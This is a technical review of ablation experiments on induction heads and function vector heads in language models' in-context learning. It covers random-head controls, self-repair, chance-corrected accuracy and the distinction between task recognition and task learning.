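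Removing random heads as a control can also move the score in the opposite direction from removing induction heads. In Bajaj and colleagues' test with 500 words, removing 100 induction heads from the base Llama-3.1-8B lowers the probability of the next word only slightly, from 0.00103 to 0.00092, while removing 100 random heads raises it to 0.00934. Nearly all of the tenfold difference between the two ablated models therefore comes from the increase after removing random heads. Researchers need to compare the model without induction heads with the intact model as well as with the control.

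### How many heads to remove

In a model with 1,024 heads, Crosbie and Shutova remove about 10 to 31 heads, and Yin and Steinhardt remove up to 205. The two studies are most comparable when they remove few heads, because there are few strong induction heads and a large ablation also removes weaker ones. However, the remaining heads are less able to compensate for a large ablation.

Testing only one size can miss a sudden change. In Bajaj and colleagues' test on the base Gemma-2-9B, the intact model gives the next word a probability of 0.071.

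| Heads removed | Induction heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.096 |
| 20 | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| 30 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Removing 20 induction heads has no more effect than removing 20 random heads. Removing ten more induction heads lowers the probability from 0.053 to 0.002, far below the random control. Whether induction heads appear to matter more than random ones therefore depends on how many are removed, even for the same model and task, although this test does not measure few-shot accuracy.

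Two explanations fit the sudden drop. The heads ranked 21st to 30th may matter more than those ranked above them, since an induction score measures attention, not importance. Or these ten heads may have made up for the first 20 until they were removed as well. Ablating only the heads ranked 21st to 30th would help distinguish the two, because it should have little effect if the second explanation is right.

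The largest controls in this test deserve little weight. In all four base models, the published probabilities for removing 200 and 300 random heads are identical to five decimal places. Removing another 100 heads would probably change the probabilities in at least one model, so the larger control may not have removed more heads than the smaller one.

Bajaj and colleagues also ablated induction heads in only the upper or lower half of the layers. This reduced the probability of the next word less than ablating the same number across all layers, and they conclude that the heads responsible are spread throughout the model. But choosing 100 heads from half of the layers requires going further down the ranking, so the effect may be smaller partly because some of those heads are weaker.

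### Self-repair

When an experimenter removes a head, later parts of the model can compensate for the loss. This is called self-repair, and it can make a head look unused even though the intact model uses it.

Suppose that the right answer leads its strongest rival by 3.0. One head contributes 2.0 of this directly, a later head contributes 0.2, and the rest of the model contributes 0.8. After the experimenter removes the first head, the later head's contribution rises to 1.5, so the lead falls only to 2.3. If $D$ is the head's direct contribution and $T$ is the total change in the lead after ablation, the share repaired is

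$$R = 1 - \frac{T}{D} = 1 - \frac{0.7}{2.0} = 0.65$$

The model still answers correctly, so accuracy does not fall, even though the head had supplied two thirds of the correct answer's original lead.

Wang and colleagues found a clear case of compensation between heads in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a few heads copy the name "Mary" to the end. When the team disabled these heads, the correct name's lead over the other name fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed compensation between whole attention layers in a model with seven billion parameters. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer with how much the answer changed when they ablated that layer. The change was often much smaller than the direct contribution, even though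 the model's training did not use dropout, which randomly disables units and so might encourage backups.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extends the evidence for self-repair to single heads in several model families, using ordinary training text instead of a narrow task. It reports that self-repair is usually incomplete and varies greatly between prompts. On some prompts, the model overcorrects, so removing a helpful head makes the right answer more likely.

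Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that contribute to self-repair. One is the final normalisation step, which rescales the model's internal vector to a standard size. If removing a head shrinks the vector from length 10 to length 8, this step enlarges everything that remains by a quarter, including other evidence for the right answer. They estimate that this can restore up to about 30% of a head's direct effect. The other mechanism involves a small number of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of the head's signal and cancel less when the head is removed. Neither mechanism requires a second head that does the same job, so self-repair doesn't prove that the model has a dedicated backup.

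Self-repair weakens null results more than positive ones. If a model does about as well as its random control, the removed heads may have been unused, or other parts of the model may have replaced them. Llama loses over 30 points without ten of its heads, so any repair there was plainly insufficient.

Yin and Steinhardt's central result comes from ablating induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads. Some of the spared heads also match prefixes, which would make them well suited to compensate for the removed induction heads. If they do compensate, the ablation shows that the model can do the tasks without the other induction heads, but not that the intact model doesn't use them. One could test this by measuring whether the spared heads contribute more to the right answer after the ablation than before it. Neither Yin and Steinhardt nor Crosbie and Shutova report such a measurement.

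## How the choice of task and score affects the result

Two teams can ablate the same heads in the same way and still report different drops in performance if they use different tasks or score answers differently. The table compares the few-shot tests in several of the studies. It also covers two studies of text classification, *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) and *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* by Yang, Cho and Inoue. The chance level is the accuracy of a model that picks one of the possible answers at random.

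| Study | Tasks | Right answer among the examples? | Examples | What counts as correct | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosbie and Shutova | Letter patterns and word pairs, two classes | Yes | 5 or 10 | Right label is more probable than the other label | 50% |
| Crosbie and Shutova | Word pairs, four classes | Yes | 20 | Right label is the most probable of the four | 25% |
| Crosbie and Shutova | Seven language tasks | Yes | 10 | Right label is more probable than the other label | 50% |
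| Doan and colleagues | Letter patterns and word pairs | Yes | 10 | Next token is the right label | None fixed, since any word can come next |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 19 mixed tasks | In some tasks | 10 | Output is the right answer | Differs by task |
| Kapl and colleagues | 19 mixed tasks | In some tasks | 10 | Partial credit for shared words | Differs by task |
| Yang and colleagues | Seven classification datasets | Usually | 8 | Output is the right label | 40.5% on average, if the output is a label |
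| Cho and colleagues | Six classification datasets | Often | 4 | Right label is the most probable label | 32.5% on average |

### Where the right answer comes from

Crosbie and Shutova balance the classes in each prompt, so "Foo" and "Bar" each appear about five times among ten examples. A head that copies the labels it attends to can supply the answer, as long as it attends more to the correct label. In the country–capital task, the model has to retrieve "Rome" from what it learned in training, and the examples only indicate what kind of fact to retrieve.

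Many tasks fall between these two. If a task has $K$ equally common answers and the experimenter draws $n$ examples at random, the right answer is among them with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^n$$

If the examples' answers are drawn uniformly at random, a prompt with ten examples has a 94% chance of including the right answer when there are four possible answers, and a 5% chance when there are 200. Even a classification prompt may lack the right label. Cho and colleagues use only four examples, and one of their datasets has six labels, so about half of its prompts would lack the right one.

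The answer can also be in the query itself. Yin and Steinhardt list 45 tasks, including those they used only to score heads. In 13 of these, which they call extractive, the model has to pick out a word from the query, such as the first item of a list. They call the other 32 abstractive. These include naming capitals and translating words, but also classifying film reviews and news topics, where the same labels recur throughout the examples. Copying from the examples can therefore give the right answer in some abstractive tasks.

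### Correcting for chance

To see how much of a model's learned accuracy survives an ablation, one can subtract the chance level $c$ from both scores:

$$Q = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - c}{A_{\text{intact}} - c}$$

On the repetition task with ten examples, removing the 1% of Llama's heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowers accuracy from 91.3% to 59.7%. Chance is 50%, so the model keeps 9.7 of its original 41.3 points above chance, or 23%, although it keeps about two thirds of its raw accuracy. When random heads are removed instead, accuracy is 85.9%, and the model keeps 87% of the points above chance.

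The same correction gives the following results for Llama's other pattern tasks. The four-class tasks have 20 examples and the others have ten.

| Task | Chance | Points lost, induction heads | Above-chance accuracy kept, induction heads removed | Above-chance accuracy kept, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 50% | 31.6 | 23% | 87% |
| Recursion | 50% | 23.6 | 43% | 88% |
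| Centre-embedding | 50% | 27.4 | 10% | 81% |
| Fruit and furniture pairs, two classes | 50% | 3.2 | 94% | 100% |
| Fruit and furniture pairs, four classes | 25% | 23.1 | 57% | 97% |
| Vegetable and body-part pairs, four classes | 25% | 25.4 | 55% | 91% |

Accuracy falls by almost the same number of points on recursion and on the four-class fruit and furniture pairs, but the model keeps noticeably more of its above-chance accuracy on the word pairs. Accuracy falls by fewer points on centre-embedding than on repetition but ends up closer to chance, because the intact model was less accurate on centre-embedding. The task with the largest drop in points is therefore not the one where ablation removes the largest share of above-chance accuracy.

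The correction assumes that a model without the ability would score at chance. Doan and colleagues found that the ablated model tends to answer "Bar", which does not distort the calculation when the classes are balanced. But if 70% of the right answers were "Bar", a model that always gave that label would score 70% without having learned anything. The correction also magnifies noise when the intact model's above-chance accuracy is small, because it divides by that accuracy. With five examples, the intact Llama scores only 67.3% on the repetition task, so an error of two points is 12% of its above-chance accuracy.

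### Averages over different tasks

Averaging the drop in accuracy over several tasks gives more weight to tasks with a low chance level, because accuracy on them can fall further. Suppose a model classifies 90% of film reviews correctly and names 90% of capitals. Random guessing would score 50% on the reviews and almost nothing on the capitals, so an ablation that reduced the model to guessing would lower its accuracy by 40 points on the reviews and almost 90 on the capitals.

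| What the ablation destroys | Reviews | Capitals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The ability to classify reviews | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| The ability to name capitals | 90% | 0% | 45% |

Each ablation removes one ability completely, but average accuracy falls by 20 points in one case and 45 in the other. If induction heads mainly served classification and function vector heads mainly served tasks such as naming capitals, averaging raw accuracies would make function vector heads look more than twice as important.

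An average can also make a large effect on a few tasks look small. If removing induction heads lowered accuracy by 40 points on two of Yin and Steinhardt's 19 evaluation tasks and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by only 4.2 points. They also plot each task separately with its random-guessing baseline, but they base their conclusions on the average raw accuracy. With 100 prompts per task, a score near 50% has a standard error of five points, so a single task's curve can reliably show only large effects.

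The preprint's list of tasks suggests which ones are most likely to depend strongly on induction heads. The film review and news topic tasks have labels that recur in the prompt. The four binding tasks require looking something up earlier in the text, which is at least related to induction. "Abstract clf" may be a classification task with arbitrary labels, though the preprint does not describe it. The plural and translation tasks are less likely to depend on induction heads, since the right word is seldom in the prompt to copy. A small average loss is therefore compatible with a strong dependence on induction heads in a few of the tasks.

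Opposite effects can also cancel each other. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in Ministral 3, a three-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. The team removed directions in the model's internal vectors rather than attention heads. The model uses these directions to compare a new image with the example images.

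With two examples in the prompt, this lowered accuracy on three classification benchmarks by 11, 17 and 4 points. On four matching benchmarks, in which the model must decide whether two parts of the query belong together, accuracy rose by 6.5, 5.5 and 3 points on three and fell by 2 points on the fourth. De Senneville and colleagues explain the gains by noting that the examples in a matching task show only what to do, so similarity to the example images is a distraction. The average loss was 2.7 points across all seven benchmarks, but almost 11 points across the classification benchmarks alone.

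### Recognising a task and learning its labels

Yang and colleagues distinguish task recognition, which means recognising the possible labels, from task learning, which means learning which inputs go with which label. A model that labels a scathing review "positive" has recognised the task without applying the right mapping. If it continues with "The" instead of a label, it has failed to recognise the task.

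When any word can count as the answer, accuracy is the product of two shares:

$$A = T \times A_T$$

where $T$ is the share of answers that are valid labels and $A_T$ is the share of those that are right. If the experimenter compares only the probabilities of the labels, every answer is a valid label and $T$ is always 1. The choice between these two ways of scoring can reverse the result of an ablation, as with two invented models that each answer 100 queries:

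| Model | Answers that are valid labels | Correct when any word counts | Correct when only labels count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 90 |
| B | 100 | 55 | 55 |

Suppose model A gives the right label a higher probability than the wrong one for 90 queries, but usually ranks some unrelated word above both. It can still tell which label fits a query, but it no longer reliably answers with a label. Suppose model B always answers with a valid label, but picks the right one only slightly more often than chance. Crosbie and Shutova compare only the labels, so they would rate model A much higher. Yang and colleagues count unrelated words as wrong, so they would rate model B higher.

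### Heads for recognition and heads for learning

Yang and colleagues looked for separate heads behind these two abilities, mainly in Llama-3-8B with eight examples. A language model has an output vector for each token, and it scores the token by how well the final internal vector lines up with it. The output vectors of the labels span a small subspace. A head's recognition score is the length of its output $a$ after projection into that subspace, and its learning score measures how far the projected output favours the right label $y^*$ over the wrong ones $y'$:

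$$S_{TR} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad S_{TL} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a^{T}(w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

where $P$ is the projection and $w_y$ is the output vector of label $y$.

Suppose the vectors for "positive" and "negative" are perpendicular and have length 1, and "positive" is the correct label. A head that pushes both labels up by 3 has a recognition score of 4.2 and a learning score of 0. A head that pushes "positive" up by 0.5 and "negative" down by 0.5 has a recognition score of 0.7 and a learning score of 1.4. Because the learning score is divided by the size of the push, a head with a hundredth of that effect would also have a learning score of 1.4. A high learning score alone therefore does not show that a head matters.

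The ablations provide better evidence. Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of heads in each ranking, about 30 heads, and averaged the results over seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of outputs that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, so accuracy could not exceed about 20%, below the 40.5% expected from choosing among the labels at random. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, while the share of valid labels fell by only about 10%.

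They also scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no mapping to learn. Removing the learning heads then made hardly any difference, while removing the recognition heads was still very harmful. When they instead kept the texts and replaced the labels with numbers, removing the recognition heads did little damage, while removing the learning heads mattered as before.

The type of task changes which heads seem useful. Yang and colleagues gave the model prompts without examples and added the average outputs of either the recognition heads or the learning heads to its state. For classification, the outputs of the recognition heads restored accuracy much better. When the model had to write a positive or negative film review, an open-ended task with no short list of valid answers to recognise, the outputs of the learning heads led to better ratings from another language model.

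### Which of the two do induction heads support?

Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads contribute mainly by helping the model recognise the labels. The top 10% of induction heads corresponded to roughly the top 20% in the recognition ranking but only the top 50% in the learning ranking, which is about what we would expect if the induction and learning rankings were unrelated.

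Part of this similarity probably comes from how the heads were chosen. They were ranked by how much the final colon attends to all the labels in the examples, right or wrong, rather than by a test on repeated random tokens. A head that gathers information about the set of labels will score high on this measure even if it doesn't match prefixes elsewhere, so the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores could be a different group.

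Crosbie and Shutova's results are also hard to explain by recognition alone. Their scoring compares only the labels, so ablation would not lower accuracy if it only stopped the model from restricting its answers to "Foo" or "Bar". The large losses on the letter patterns mean the ablation damaged the model's ability to choose between the labels. Their induction heads also mattered more when the labels were arbitrary, whereas the recognition heads mattered less when numbers replaced the usual labels. At least on these tasks, the strongest prefix-matching heads must contribute to learning the mapping.

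A finding by Cho and colleagues may help reconcile the two studies. In Llama 3 70B, more than half of the heads that attended unusually strongly to the labels in the examples did not attend strongly to the right label in particular. Heads that copy labels indiscriminately would help a model recognise the possible answers, and the minority that favour the right label would help it choose among them. The heads that favoured the right label also differed partly between datasets, so a ranking made on a single task can miss some of them.

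### Blocking attention to the labels

Cho and colleagues describe classification from examples in three steps. The model first collects information about each example's text at the colon before its label, then transfers that information to the label. Finally, at the colon after the query, it finds the labels whose texts resemble the query and copies them. The last two steps form an induction circuit that matches similar texts instead of identical tokens.

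One study tested each step in Llama 3 8B by setting the relevant attention to zero in every head of every layer. For comparison, it blocked the same number of randomly chosen connections. With four examples, the intact model's average accuracy was 68.55%.

| Blocked attention | Points lost | Points lost, random connections |
|---|---|---|
| Colons in the examples to the example texts | 30.60 | 1.61 |
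| Colon after the query to the query text | 28.38 | 0.55 |
| Labels to the colons before them | 3.42 | 0.18 |
| Colon after the query to the labels | 10.22 | 0.06 |

The loss of 10.22 points looks larger when compared with zero-shot accuracy than with chance. Random choice would score 32.50%, and the model keeps 72% of its accuracy above that level. Without examples, the model scores 50.65%, so the examples add 17.90 points. Blocking attention to the labels removes 57% of this gain. Zero-shot accuracy is the more relevant baseline for measuring learning from examples, because the model achieves much of its above-chance accuracy without them.

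The remaining benefit must reach the answer by another route. Cho and colleagues point out that each colon in the examples ends a shorter prompt and may already have gathered information from earlier labels. The final colon can copy that information from those colons without attending to any label. Blocking only the attention among the colons lowers the score by 1.56 points, which suggests that the model uses this route but doesn't show how much information the route could carry when the direct one is blocked.

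Blocking the labels' attention to the preceding colons lowers the score by only 3.42 points, although the proposed circuit needs the labels to contain information about their texts. A label can also attend to its text directly, which this ablation does not block. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that attending to labels matters than that the proposed sequence of steps is exactly right. It also blocks all heads at once, so it cannot show how much of the loss comes from heads with high prefix-matching scores.

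### A direct test on the letter patterns

The most direct way to compare the two sides would be to ablate Llama-3-8B's top ten induction heads while keeping its 20 strongest function vector heads, then test it on the letter patterns. If accuracy on the repetition task still fell to about 60%, overlap with those function vector heads could not explain the original loss. If accuracy stayed near 86%, as it does after ablating random heads, the overlap would be a much better explanation. Neither Crosbie and Shutova nor Yin and Steinhardt ran this test.

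Choosing which function vector heads to spare would be hard because the function vector score is poorly suited to tasks with two arbitrary labels. Suppose a head outputs evidence for "Foo" on half the prompts and for "Bar" on the other half. Its average output favours neither label, so inserting the average restores little, even if the head is essential on every prompt. The score also tends to miss heads that only help the model recognise the labels. The experimenter would probably have to rank the heads on other tasks, such as capitals and translation, and first check that removing the chosen heads affects accuracy on the letter patterns at all.
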